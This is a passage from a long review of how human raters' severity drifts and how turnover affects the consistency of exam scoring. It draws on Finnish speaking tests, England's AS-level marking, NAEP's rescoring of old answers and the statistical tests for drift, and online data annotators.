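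Exam raters also have more to go on than the boys guessing at a light, who had only one another's answers. Raters have criteria, samples and a real performance to judge. MacNeil and Sherif point out that other people's opinions have less influence when the thing being judged gives more guidance. In Solomon Asch's experiments on comparing the lengths of lines, which had plainly correct answers, group pressure affected only about 37% of judgments. A rating group's customs probably matter most when a performance is borderline. In the Finnish session, borderline performances accounted for 47% of the reasons that raters gave for being unsure.

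A direct comparison of new and experienced raters also counts against the strong version. Attali (2016), in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, gave people with little or no rating experience 20 training essays and told them the correct score immediately after each one. The 14 who passed an accuracy threshold then scored other essays. Their scores were similar in average, spread and reliability to those of 16 experts with long experience of the task. So newcomers can learn a standard in a single session, without spending years in the community. But a programme with no agreed scores could not train people this way. Attali also compared only the trainees who passed, and a board that needs to fill 28 places quickly may not be able to turn many people away.

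### Practice, selection and reform

The long records show that individual raters change over time, so turnover cannot be the only reason exams are unstable. In the English exam, individual raters were unstable, and in Finland raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience. Three other explanations are harder to rule out.

*Experienced but detached from reality* (2023) found that, among 18 raters of a high-stakes English writing exam, those who had disengaged from their community were more likely to give unreliable ratings, whatever their past experience. This is some evidence that differences in practice do not fully explain why newcomers are less consistent than a stable group. Together with the Finnish result on skipped sessions, it makes total experience a poor guide to consistency. A board that recalls a veteran after a long absence should therefore check that person's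 work as carefully as a beginner's.

But people who lose touch with the community usually stop rating as well, so they may be out of practice. One Finnish rater in the 2021 session had taken a break for family reasons and noted afterwards that their own rating standard needed checking again. This rater had stayed in the community and attended the same training as everyone else. It is only one note, and raters' uncertainty in that session had no significant relationship with their severity or consistency. Still, it shows how a gap in practice could cause the problems that researchers attribute to separation from colleagues. To distinguish these two causes, a programme could ask some absent raters to attend the training and discussions without rating, and others to rate practice recordings alone.

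Selection could make a retained group look stable even if nobody learns anything. If 20 people join and the erratic half leave or lose their jobs within a year, the ten who remain are more consistent on average than the original 20. The Finnish programme continuously monitors whether its raters are consistent and close to the others in severity, so this kind of selection may well happen there. It could help explain why all 27 volunteers in 2021 had acceptable fit statistics.

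Following the same people reduces this problem. If a rater was consistent before skipping a session and inconsistent afterwards, a permanent difference between good and bad raters can't be the reason, but a temporary one could be. For example, someone who starts a demanding job may skip the spring session and then rush through the autumn one, and would have rated badly in autumn even without the break. Raters were not randomly assigned to stay, leave or skip, and statistical adjustment cannot fully make up for that.

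Reforms are the hardest to separate from turnover, because a reform can cause turnover. Remote work may attract people who live far from the test centre and put off those who liked meeting colleagues. A new lead examiner may recruit new raters and choose different training samples. If severity then changes, the new raters, the new samples and remote work are all possible causes.

The effect of a new lead examiner is hard to isolate because the job is unlikely to have changed hands more than a few times in ten years. With 59,899 examinees, researchers can estimate severity in each session quite precisely, but with so few handovers, anything else that happened in the same year could be responsible for a change in severity. The 45 sessions help if the reforms came at different times, because the analyst can then see whether severity moved when the lead examiner changed or when the rating went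 online. A programme planning to move rating online could get a much clearer estimate of the effect by choosing half of its raters at random to go online a year before the rest and giving both halves some of the same recordings.

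## England's AS-level papers, 2009 to 2011: drift when each answer is marked once

In the Finnish speaking test, one rater listens to all of a candidate's recordings. English exam boards often scan written papers and split them into separate answers, so several raters may mark a candidate's paper, but only one marks each answer. Seven boards marked 45% of their papers this way in summer 2012, according to *Quality of Marking* (2014), a review by Ofqual, England's exams regulator.

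Baird and colleagues examined this system for Ofqual in 2013. They used marks from 2009 to 2011 on one geography paper and one psychology paper at AS level, which students usually take a year before A-levels. In total, the geography paper had 32,926 entries and the psychology paper had 20,276. Geography candidates wrote six answers, each worth 10 or 15 marks. The psychology paper mixed multiple-choice questions, which a computer marked, with short and long written answers.

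Software dealt the answers out at random, usually giving a rater a run of answers to the same question. A geography rater marked about 2,100 answers a year and a psychology rater about 4,400. The board checked their work in two ways:

- It hid seeded items, which the principal examiner had already marked, among the ordinary answers. In 2011, fewer than 0.2% of the answers served as seeds, but many raters marked each one.
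- Team leaders re-marked about 10% of the geography answers and 6% of the psychology answers in 2011. They could see the first mark, and where they disagreed, their own mark replaced it.

Most of the other answers received one mark from one person, so the records do not show what a second rater would have given. Hidden seeds are still the usual check on on-screen marking, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). A rater who marks a seed very differently may have to stop and retrain. Ofqual (2025) counted more than 17 million scripts and about 73,000 examiner contracts in the summer 2025 exams.

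### Within one marking season

To look for drift, Baird and colleagues put each rater's answers in the order they were marked and divided them into four equal batches. They used generalizability theory, a method that splits the variation in marks into parts due to questions, raters, batches and combinations of these. If the whole group had become stricter during the month of marking, marks would have fallen from the first batch to the last, but the variation due to batches was practically zero for both papers in all three years.

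Individual raters could still have drifted in opposite directions, which would show up as variation due to the combination of rater and batch. This combination accounted for 2% of the variation in geography in 2009, 1% in psychology in 2011 and almost nothing in the other four cases. Baird and colleagues concluded there was no evidence of drift within a season.

The percentages look small partly because candidates and questions account for most of the variation in marks. In geography in 2009, the 2% means that raters typically moved about 0.4 marks per answer around their own usual level, compared with a typical difference between raters of about 0.5. But the effect disappeared in the next two years, and some variance estimates in the same analysis were negative, which is impossible for a true variance and shows how imprecise the estimates were. The analysis also left out the one or two new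 raters, whose standards might have been the most likely to shift.

### From one year to the next

Baird and colleagues also correlated the severity of returning raters between years. They used the many-facet Rasch model for psychology and multilevel models for both subjects. A multilevel model is a regression that separates the effects of the rater, the question and the answer. They fitted the multilevel models only to seeded answers and answers that a team leader had re-marked.

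| Paper and method | Years compared | Returning raters | Correlation in severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, Rasch | 2009 and 2010 | 9 | 0.00 (0.69 without one outlier) |
| Psychology, Rasch | 2010 and 2011 | 13 | 0.28 (0.77 without one outlier) |
| Psychology, Rasch | 2009 and 2011 | 9 | 0.57 |
| Psychology, multilevel | All pairs of years | Not given by pair | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Geography, multilevel | All pairs of years | Not given by pair | 0.50 to 0.53 |

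The psychology correlations are very imprecise because there were only nine raters. With that number, a correlation of 0.00 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.66 to 0.66, and a correlation of 0.57 has one from about −0.15 to 0.90. Dropping the outlier from the first comparison leaves eight raters, and even a correlation of 0.69 is then just short of significance at the 5% level. Dropping the outlier would be right if a recording error caused it, but a board needs to find a rater who really went from strict to lenient.

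The study's chapters give different counts of returning raters. The table uses the Rasch chapter's figures. The multilevel chapter reports 52 psychology raters, of whom 23 worked in all three years, nine in two and 20 in one. This can't be right, because only 21 people rated psychology in 2009. The researchers probably gave the geography counts by mistake, since geography had a pool of 52 raters and used 36, 34 and 37 of them in the three years. Both sets of numbers add up to 107 rater-years. The Rasch chapter's psychology counts fit the reported pool of 49 if only four people worked in all three years.

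On these figures, nine of the 21 psychology raters from 2009 (43%) returned in 2010, as did at least 23 of the 36 geography raters (64%). Geography also had the more stable severities, which is consistent with the English language exam's history. But two subjects are too few to show a pattern, and severity was also easier to measure in geography because raters differed more. On seeded answers, raters typically differed from the average rater by 0.44 marks in geography and 0.19 in psychology.

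A correlation of about 0.5 may also understate how stable the geography raters were. Baird and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.54 between the same raters' severity on seeded answers and on answers that team leaders had re-marked. The two checks therefore measure partly different things, even when the rater hasn't changed. In geography, the typical difference between raters was 0.44 marks on the seeded answers but only about 0.05 on the re-marked ones, most likely because team leaders tended to accept the first mark.

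Even if the geography correlations are taken at face value, last year's severity estimates would be a weak basis for correcting this year's marks. Subtracting last year's full estimate would remove at most 6% of the error variance that comes from returning raters' severity. Subtracting about half the estimate, the best prediction when the correlation is 0.5, would remove 25% to 28%.

### When groups of raters share no answers

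The correlations compare raters with one another, so they cannot show whether the whole group became stricter. Measuring that would require a reliable link between the years, which these papers did not have.

The same problem can arise within one day. Sick (2013), in *Rasch Measurement in Language Education Part 7*, describes a speech contest where 51 students spoke in three rooms, each with its own panel of three judges. The three highest scorers won prizes. When an organiser analysed the results, the software gave a warning of "3 disjoint subsets", because no judge or student had taken part in more than one room. A winner may have scored highly because of a better speech or because of a more lenient panel.

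Suppose two teams of raters mark different candidates, and in both teams an average answer has a 62% chance of getting the higher of two adjacent marks. In the Rasch model, if the other terms are zero, this happens when the answer's quality exceeds the rater's severity by 0.5 logits. Many combinations of quality and severity give that difference.

| Possible explanation | Team A's severity | Quality of A's candidates | Team B's severity | Quality of B's candidates | Chance of the higher mark in both teams |
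|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is strict with strong candidates, B is lenient with weak ones | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 62% |
| The teams and their candidates are alike | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| A is lenient with weak candidates, B is strict with strong ones | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 62% |

Team A's severity and its candidates' quality are both 0.5 lower in the second row than in the first, so the difference between them is the same. With 10,000 more answers from each team, the analyst could estimate the 62% very precisely but still not know which row is true. Comparisons within a team are unaffected, because if one member of team A is 0.3 logits stricter than another, that gap is the same in every row.

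If team B's raters also mark some of team A's answers, the marks can show which explanation is right. An average shared answer has an 82% chance of getting the higher mark under the first explanation, 62% under the second and 38% under the third. One shared answer is enough to link the teams formally, but it takes many to tell these percentages apart.

Raters can be put on one scale even if some pairs share no work. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, each of 99 raters judged four music samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and this chain linked them all. However, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) found in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* that when most work gets only one rating, severity and ability estimates are most precise if all raters score the same linking set. Hidden seeds can serve as that set if every rater marks them.

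Links can also fail without anyone intending it. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, by McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), covers 142,030 marks from a clinical exam for doctors. All the examiners were connected in the full data, but the data from just two consecutive sittings fell into 19 unconnected groups.

Without a link between two teams of raters, the analyst has to assume either that the teams are equally severe or that their candidates are equally good. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, from the manual of the Rasch software that Baird and colleagues used, describes a similar case in which groups of people did different tasks. The analyst can treat the tasks as equally hard or the groups as equally able, and the manual recommends trying both. Random allocation supports treating the candidates as equally good. But the AS-level software could allocate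 only the answers available at the time, and raters worked at different speeds, so their batches may not have been perfectly comparable.

To compare raters' severity across exam years, Baird and colleagues needed something that stayed the same from one year to the next. The AS-level papers had no questions in common, and candidates who retook the exam might have learned something in between. Using returning raters as the link would have meant assuming that their severity had not changed, which was what the researchers wanted to find out. They therefore ran the Rasch model separately for each year, so their results couldn't show whether the whole group of raters had become stricter.

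The multilevel model did have a reference point, the principal examiner's marks on the seeded answers. For a geography answer with a reference mark of 7, the model predicts that raters would give 6.9 in 2009, 7.1 in 2010 and 7.0 in 2011. The group therefore kept close to the principal examiner's standard. But that examiner marked new seeds every year, so these figures would not have changed if the examiner and the raters had become more lenient together.

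A larger dataset has the same problem. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million marks from checks on the 2017 exams. They also compared six-mark questions over time and found that raters were about as consistent with the reference marks in 2017 as in 2013. This is good evidence that raters kept following their senior examiners, but it can't show whether the senior examiners' standard moved. They also warn that a board could improve its figures by choosing seeds that are easy to mark.

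### Why three methods disagreed about the size of the effect

Baird and colleagues used the Rasch model to estimate how much each psychology candidate's total would change after correcting for the raters' severity. The average change, ignoring direction, was 6.0 marks in 2009, 5.8 in 2010 and 1.5 in 2011, on an 80-mark paper. The effects estimated with generalizability theory and the multilevel models were much smaller. In the generalizability analysis, differences in raters' overall severity explained only about 1% of the variation in psychology marks and 3% to 6% in geography.

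Part of the gap arises because the Rasch figures refer to a whole paper and the others to single answers. The generalizability estimates for psychology in 2009 imply a typical rater error of about 0.4 marks per answer, including severity that varies by question. Over 16 answers marked by different people, errors of this size would change a paper's total by about 1.3 marks on average, far below the Rasch figure of 6.0. The same calculation for 2011 gives about 1.0, which is fairly close to the Rasch figure of 1.5.

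The spread of the large Rasch figures is also odd. If corrections scatter around zero in a bell curve and average 6.0 marks in size, many should be very small and some very large, giving the sizes a standard deviation of about 4.5. Baird and colleagues report 1.9 for 2009 and 1.3 for 2010, so few candidates can have had a correction near zero. That is hard to explain if several randomly chosen raters shared each paper. A shift common to many candidates would fit better, and it would have little to do with which raters they got. The 2011 figures look much more like a bell curve, so 1 to 1.5 marks is a more believable estimate than 6.

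The Rasch analysis also had a weak basis for comparing raters. Most answers were marked only once, so the raters were connected mainly through candidates whose answers had gone to different people. If a candidate does well on the answers that other raters mark and badly on the one that rater B marks, the model's estimate of rater B's strictness rises, even though the candidate may not have revised that topic.

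Many candidates did not fit the Rasch model. In psychology, between 4.2% and 7.8% had a fit statistic above 2, where 1 is expected, and in geography about 10% fitted badly. The model assumes that raters keep the same order of severity on every question and for every candidate, but the generalizability analysis found small departures from this. Baird and colleagues therefore caution against relying on the Rasch results, even though the raters and questions fitted well. Statisticians are still working on these assumptions, and *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models usually treat a rater's severity as the same for everyone and unaffected by the order in which work is marked.

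The three analyses also used different sets of marks. The Rasch analysis relied mainly on answers that were marked only once, while the multilevel models excluded them.

### Spreading a candidate's answers over several raters

A candidate whose whole paper goes to one harsh rater loses marks on every answer. If ten raters share the paper, some are likely to be harsh and others lenient. In *Why Item Mark?*, Pinot de Moira (2011) argues that sharing a paper makes the total more reliable, and that even two raters are better than one.

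Suppose a paper has n answers, shared equally among k raters whose severities vary independently with a standard deviation of σ marks per answer. The typical error in the total is then

nσ / √k

With ten answers and a σ of 0.5, splitting the paper among ten raters cuts this error by more than two thirds. It does not reduce a shift that all the raters share, such as everyone becoming 0.3 marks stricter per answer.

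| Raters sharing the paper | Typical error from differences in severity | Marks lost if all raters become 0.3 stricter per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Splitting a script among raters helps less if each rater is harsh on some questions and lenient on others, because one rater's errors then partly cancel anyway. If a rater's errors on the ten questions were unrelated, the typical error would be 1.6 marks whether one rater marked all ten questions or ten raters marked one each. Ofqual's review describes an experiment by Black and Curcin that came close to this. Twelve examiners marked 50 scripts both whole and question by question. When they were harsh or lenient, it was usually only on particular questions. Splitting the scripts seemed to eliminate the most extreme grading errors but did not make candidates more likely to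 get the correct grade.

Marking answers separately prevented the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression from one answer affects the marks for the next. The examiners' marks were slightly more consistent across questions when they marked whole scripts, with a coefficient of 0.795 against 0.752. Ofqual takes this as a possible sign of more consistent marking, but the halo effect could also have caused it, by making a candidate's marks more alike than the answers deserved.

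Two geography papers that switched to question-by-question marking and then back again provide better evidence of a benefit. Wheadon and Pinot de Moira (2013), in *Gains in marking reliability from item-level marking*, found that marking was substantially more reliable for the highest-performing candidates when these papers were marked question by question.

Sharing out a paper among raters does not make the mark on any one answer more reliable. Using the 2011 psychology data, Baird and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in single marks on seeded answers reflected real differences between the answers. The share was 94% for one six-mark question but only 29% for a five-mark question. On the five-mark question, differences in severity accounted for 9% of the variation, and most of the rest came from raters disagreeing about particular answers, so correcting for severity would have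 helped little. Averaging two raters' marks on each answer would have raised the share to about 45%. The shares for ordinary answers may be higher, because examiners did not choose the seeds at random and may have favoured answers that were hard to mark.

Averaging across raters doesn't remove a shift they all share, and a fault in training could cause one. Baird, Meadows and colleagues had found clear differences between teams of A-level raters who trained face to face. In the AS-level study, where nearly all training was online, Baird and colleagues found no differences between teams when they used generalizability theory, and only very small ones, in geography, when they used the multilevel model. The common training may have kept marking similar across teams, but any mistake in it would have reached every rater.

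## Scoring old answers again: how US tests check a new group of raters

The study of England's AS-level papers could not show whether the raters as a group had become stricter, because it had no reliable link between the years. A testing programme can create a link by bringing back some of last year's raters as anchor raters, or by having this year's raters score some of last year's answers again. Bringing back raters costs little extra, but they may have changed since last year. Rescoring avoids that problem because the old answers stay the same, though the programme has to pay people to score them a second time.

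### When the anchor raters disagree

O'Neill (1999), in *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time*, explains how to use anchor raters. The analyst estimates every rater's severity in the new round and checks whether the anchor raters have kept their positions relative to one another. If they have, the analyst assumes their severity has not changed and shifts the new scale until their severities match the old ones. This puts the new raters on the old scale too. If one anchor rater's position has shifted relative to the others, the analyst treats that person as a new rater and relies on the remaining anchors.

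The procedure can fail when few raters return. In O'Neill's example, only four of the ten raters, A to D, have a known severity from earlier rounds. In the new round, A and C are more lenient relative to B and D than they used to be. Either A and C have become more lenient or B and D have become stricter, and O'Neill considers both equally plausible. The table illustrates the example with invented severities in logits and adds K, one of the six new raters.

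| Rater | Severity in the old round | New round, if B and D have not changed | New round, if A and C have not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| K (new) | – | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The gaps between raters are the same in the last two columns. For example, K is 0.2 logits more lenient than A in both. The new ratings fit both columns equally well, because adding 0.4 to every rater's severity and every candidate's quality changes no prediction. But the candidates' estimated quality is 0.4 logits higher in the last column, so if the pass mark is a fixed point on the scale, some of them pass under one explanation and fail under the other. Averaging the changes of all four anchor raters doesn't help much, because every estimate is then 0.2 logits off, whichever explanation is true.

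O'Neill proposes checking the raters' records, because raters who were stable in the past are less likely to be the ones who changed. Suppose A's and C's severity has typically changed by 0.1 logits from one round to the next, and B's and D's by 0.3. If the four raters change independently and their changes follow a bell curve, the best estimate is that B and D became 0.36 logits stricter and A and C became 0.04 logits more lenient.

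A programme can also use these records to choose anchor raters before a round begins. O'Neill points out that a rater whose severity jumps from round to round may still be consistent within each round. That rater can keep rating, but the analyst should estimate their severity separately for each round.

Some raters are steady enough to serve as anchors for years. *A Longitudinal Study of Judge Leniency* (Lunz, 1999) followed 57 judges through 17 sittings of a US clinical exam in histology, the study of tissue, between 1987 and 1996. Lunz and O'Neill (1997) probably reviewed the same ten years of judging. Lunz rated the judges' severity on a scale from 0 (most lenient) to 100 (most severe). One judge missed four sittings in a row and another did so twice, yet each stayed within about 10 points. Two others moved from relatively severe to relatively lenient. Lunz presents these judges as examples,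 so they don't show how common each pattern is.

The remedy is weakest when turnover is high, because experienced raters who leave can no longer serve as anchors. The average judge in Lunz's study worked at six of the 17 sittings, and some worked at only one. A short record can also be misleading. One judge's severity varied over the first several sittings and then hardly changed, so a board that relied on the early record would have rejected a good anchor rater. Even with a long record, a board cannot detect a shift that all the anchor raters share.

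Uto (2020) used simulations in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* to estimate how many returning raters and repeated tasks are needed to link two rounds of a test accurately. Uto counted a link as accurate if its errors were about as small as those expected when the two rounds have similar candidates, raters and tasks and so need no link. With 100 candidates, ten tasks and ten raters who each rated every response, one returning rater and two repeated tasks were enough.

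Much more overlap was needed when each rater saw only a small part of the work. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, five tasks and 20 raters, two of whom rated each performance, the link needed at least seven returning raters even when all five tasks were repeated. When only one or two tasks were repeated, even ten returning raters, half the group, were too few.

Uto also let about half of the anchor raters and repeated tasks shift by small random amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.10 logits for raters. Adding one or two more anchor raters and repeated tasks was enough to restore accuracy. But random shifts partly cancel out, whereas the two raters who changed in O'Neill's example shifted in the same direction.

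### Old answers in a national survey

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government programme that tests samples of students in reading, mathematics and other subjects. According to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs it, 152 people scored written answers in reading in 2017 and 327 did so in 2019. At least 175 of the 2019 raters, more than half, therefore had not scored reading in 2017. With so many new raters, NAEP has good reason to score old answers again to link its results across years.

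NAEP checks scoring consistency both within and between years. Within a year, a second person scores about 5% of the answers to each question in large assessments (1,000 of 20,000) and 25% in smaller ones (500 of 2,000). Between years, the current raters score a pool of answers to the same question from an earlier assessment, and staff compare the new scores with the old ones.

NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process* explained in 2005 that raters must meet the standard on old answers before they start on new ones. They then score old answers alongside new ones, and must keep meeting the standard to continue. This check depends on NAEP reusing some questions. The AS-level papers had new questions every year, so their raters would have had to learn the previous year's mark scheme before scoring old answers.

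The main test is whether new raters agree with the old scores about as often as two raters agreed with each other in the earlier year. NCES allows the agreement rate to differ by up to 8 percentage points on questions with two or three score points and by up to 10 points on questions with four to six. If two raters gave the same score to 90% of answers to a two-point question in the earlier year, the new raters should match at least 82% of the old scores.

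An agreement rate does not show whether scores rose or fell. Suppose in the earlier year the second rater scored 5% of answers one point higher than the first rater and 5% one point lower. The new raters score 2% of the old answers one point higher and 14% one point lower. Agreement falls from 90% to 84%, which is within the tolerance, but the average score on the old answers drops by 0.12 points.

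NCES therefore also monitors the average. NCES's *t statistics* describes a check that calculates t by dividing the average difference between new and old scores by its standard error. If t was below −1.5 or above 1.5, the raters had to stop until the trainer and supervisor had agreed on a remedy, usually a discussion of sample answers or retraining. In the example above, t would be −7.0 for 500 old answers. NCES estimates that about 15% of comparisons would fall outside these limits by chance.

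Changes in procedure that might alter raters' standards can also make these comparisons useless. In the 2002 writing assessment, pairs or groups of raters often discussed each answer to a difficult question, but by 2007 everyone scored alone. NCES's *Writing Interrater Agreement* gives this as the main reason agreement rates differed significantly between the two years. NCES has no cross-year figures for the 2008 arts assessment because scoring procedures had changed, and none for writing in 2011, when students first took that test on computers.

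### How choosing old answers can create false drift

Programmes often avoid choosing old answers purely at random. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023) explain in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* that if few students earned the top score last time, a random selection will contain hardly any top answers. This makes it hard to check how the new raters treat such answers, which matters if students have improved. Programmes may therefore pick equal numbers of answers from each score. Others pick half this way and half in proportion to the original scores, and NAEP uses a similar mixture.

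Donoghue and Sgammato use three small tables to show how the selection of old answers can mislead. In each table, the new raters score 100 old answers, and at each old score they give half of the answers a 1 and half a 2. The tables differ only in which old answers the staff picked.

| Old answers picked | Old score | New score of 1 | New score of 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of 1s and 2s | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
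| | 2 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Mostly 2s | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| | 2 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Mostly 1s | 1 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

With equal numbers, the average is 1.5 both times and there seems to be no drift. When staff pick mostly 2s, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the new raters look much stricter, with a t of −6.8. When staff pick mostly 1s, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and the same raters look more lenient, with a t of 4.7. (The published tables label the rows as new scores, apparently by mistake, since the selection fixes the old scores.)

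Real raters are not this random, but the problem remains when they are fairly reliable. McClellan and colleagues give the example of a question scored 0 or 1, on which 80% of answers got a 1 in the earlier year. Another rater would give a 1 to 90% of the answers that got a 1 and to 40% of those that got a 0. The new raters behave exactly like the old ones. The first three rows of the table show results from McClellan and colleagues, and the last two apply the same percentages to other selections.

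| Share of 1s among the old answers picked | Share of 1s from the new raters | Apparent change | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the earlier year | 80% | None | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 points stricter | 87% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 75% | 5 points more lenient | 81% | 0.53 |
| 65%, half equal and half proportional | 72.5% | 7.5 points more lenient | 79.5% | 0.53 |
| 50%, equal numbers | 65% | 15 points more lenient | 75% | 0.50 |

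The cause is error in the old scores. Some answers that got a 0 deserved a 1, and another rater will often give them a 1. If staff pick extra 0s, they also pick more of these answers, so scores rise even though the standard is the same. When the selection matches the original distribution, 8% of the answers move up and 8% move down, and the changes cancel. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement while allowing for chance, also depends on the selection. In the second row it falls while the agreement rate rises.

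These errors are large enough that a question can fail NAEP's checks even when nothing about the raters has changed. In the last row, agreement is 9 points below the earlier rate of 84%, which exceeds the 8-point tolerance. With the mixed selection, agreement would be within the tolerance, but t would be about 3.8 for 500 answers, far above the limit of 1.5.

A selection can also hide real drift. Suppose the new raters are stricter and give a 1 to only 86% of the answers that used to get a 1 and to 34% of those that got a 0. With the mixed selection, the share of 1s rises from 65% to 67.8%, so these stricter raters look slightly more lenient. If 71% of the selected answers are old 1s, the share stays at about 71%. According to McClellan and colleagues, *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) had already shown that some selections leave practically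 no chance of detecting a real change.

### Comparing like with like

The correction that Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comes from Donoghue and Eckerly (2024). It uses the double scoring from the earlier year as a baseline. The analyst compares the two years separately for each old score:

1. Take the answers that got a particular score, such as 0, from the first rater in the earlier year, and find the average score that second raters gave them at the time.
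2. Find the average score that the new raters give to old answers with the same original score, and subtract the earlier average from it.
3. Do this for every score, then combine the differences, weighting each one by how common that score was in the earlier year.

In symbols, the combined test is

E = Σ wₖ(new averageₖ − earlier averageₖ) / √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²)

Here wₖ is the share of answers that originally got score k, and sₖ is the standard error of the difference for that score. If scoring has not changed, E should be near 0. A value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

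For the stricter raters in the example, the differences are −4 percentage points for the old 1s (86% minus 90%) and −6 points for the old 0s (34% minus 40%). Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives a fall of 4.4 points. The staff's selection of old answers affects the precision of this estimate but not its size, because the analyst only compares answers with the same original score. With 500 old answers in the mixed selection and as many double-scored answers from the earlier year, E is about −1.9, just short of significance. With 1,000 of each, it is about −2.7.

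Donoghue and Sgammato tested the method on simulated scores for 50 to 1,000 answers, in 78,750 combinations of conditions, each repeated 1,000 times. The ordinary t test gave far too many false alarms unless the selection was proportional. The weighted version of the corrected test gave false alarms about 2% of the time with every type of selection. It detected 79% of the changes in scoring on average, and in at least half of the conditions it detected them practically every time. It did slightly better than five alternatives, including three that Donoghue and Sgammato devised, which use the order of the scores but not the size of the differences between them.

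The 79% understates how often the test detects changes in severity. In one sixth of the conditions with a change, only the raters' discrimination had changed, and the test seldom detected that. In the other conditions with a change, the average detection rate was probably above 90%.

But even the smallest simulated change in severity was large, at half a standard deviation of answer quality. On a two-score question with moderate discrimination, this shift would reduce the share of answers getting the higher score from 50% to about 36%, a drop about three times as big as the 4.4 points in the example. The study therefore does not show good power to detect the small shifts that many drift studies report.

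A programme without double scoring from the earlier year can still reweight the results so that each old score counts in proportion to how common it originally was. In the example, this also gives a fall of 4.4 points. Donoghue and colleagues found that reweighting gives the right result on average, but that the usual significance tests may not be valid.

Donoghue and Sgammato note that when retraining does not remove the drift, a programme may have to treat the question as a different one in each year, or drop it. NCES may analyse a question separately by year when the response patterns differ markedly. This keeps the difference out of the trend but leaves one fewer question to connect the years.

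### Drift that builds up over several rounds

Small changes in scoring can go unnoticed from round to round and still add up. If raters become two percentage points stricter in each round and staff compare them only with the round before, each change may look like chance, but after five rounds the standard has moved by ten points. Rescoring some of the oldest answers in every round would make the total change easier to see.

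Corey Palermo, Michael Bunch and Kirk Ridge of Measurement Incorporated looked for this kind of accumulation in the multi-state US school tests of 2016 to 2018. In all three rounds, raters scored answers that experts had already scored. The researchers estimated shifts in scoring with a regression model that accounted for differences among answers, questions and raters, then applied those shifts to students' reported scores. The combined effect was less than one point, which is under a quarter of 1% of even the shortest reporting scale.

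Because the expert scores were a fixed reference, they would have revealed a shift shared by all the raters. They should also contain less error than a single ordinary rater's score, which makes uneven selection less of a problem. The estimate includes both drift and turnover but does not separate them.

Three rounds are too few to rule out slow drift over a decade. But even if scores kept moving by half a point a year in the same direction, they would shift by five points in ten years, or about 1% of the shortest scale. The result may not hold for programmes that don't check their raters against expert scores, since those checks may be part of the reason these raters stayed close to the standard.

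## Annotators who work online for weeks, months or years

Exam boards can train their raters together and bring many of them back the next year. Most people who label data for AI systems work online, usually for pay, and can stop whenever they like. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) found little sign that such workers tire or learn how little effort will get their labels accepted, though they had expected this because the work is repetitive.

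### Steady accuracy on image tasks

Hata and colleagues studied people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who earned about $6 an hour building a large image dataset. The table covers those who completed at least 100 tasks.

| Task | Length of the project | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Average accuracy at the start | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
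| Describing parts of an image | 9 months | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 3 months | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking those questions and answers | 3 months | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' accuracy changed by just over three percentage points on average, counting rises and falls alike. A description or answer counted as accurate if a majority of other workers voted it correct. Checkers counted as accurate when they agreed with the majority.

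A majority vote alone can't reveal a shift that all the voters share. To check for one, Hata and colleagues had three new workers vote on a sample of 15,000 old descriptions and answers six months later. The new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time. This check resembles the US practice of having new raters score old exam answers, and it is good evidence that replacing the voters did not change the result.

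The figure was so high partly because most of the work was plainly correct. If two groups of voters each approved 97% of the descriptions without looking at the images, their decisions would still match 94% of the time. Majority voting also raised the figure by hiding differences between individuals. If every voter independently gives the standard answer 96.6% of the time, two majorities of three agree on 99.3% of items, but two single voters agree on 93%, which is what a project collecting one label per item would get.

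Annotators' work can also change without becoming less accurate. About 7% of the people describing images gradually shifted to generic sentences that would fit almost any picture. These descriptions counted as accurate because they were still true, but they were less useful for training a model.

The third reason for the stability is that weak workers tend to leave. In an experiment with 1,134 people, Hata and colleagues hid questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. They randomly assigned workers to a required accuracy of either 96% or 70% on these questions, and let only some of them see their score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four conditions, with no significant differences, so people did not adjust their effort to the requirement. But of the 267 who had to meet the 96% requirement and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below 96%.

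Enforcing such a strict limit also drives out ordinary workers, which creates turnover without making anyone more accurate. The score covered the last 30 hidden questions, so two mistakes put a worker below the 96% limit. A worker who is right 95.5% of the time, the median in a pilot study, would be below it about 39% of the time by chance.

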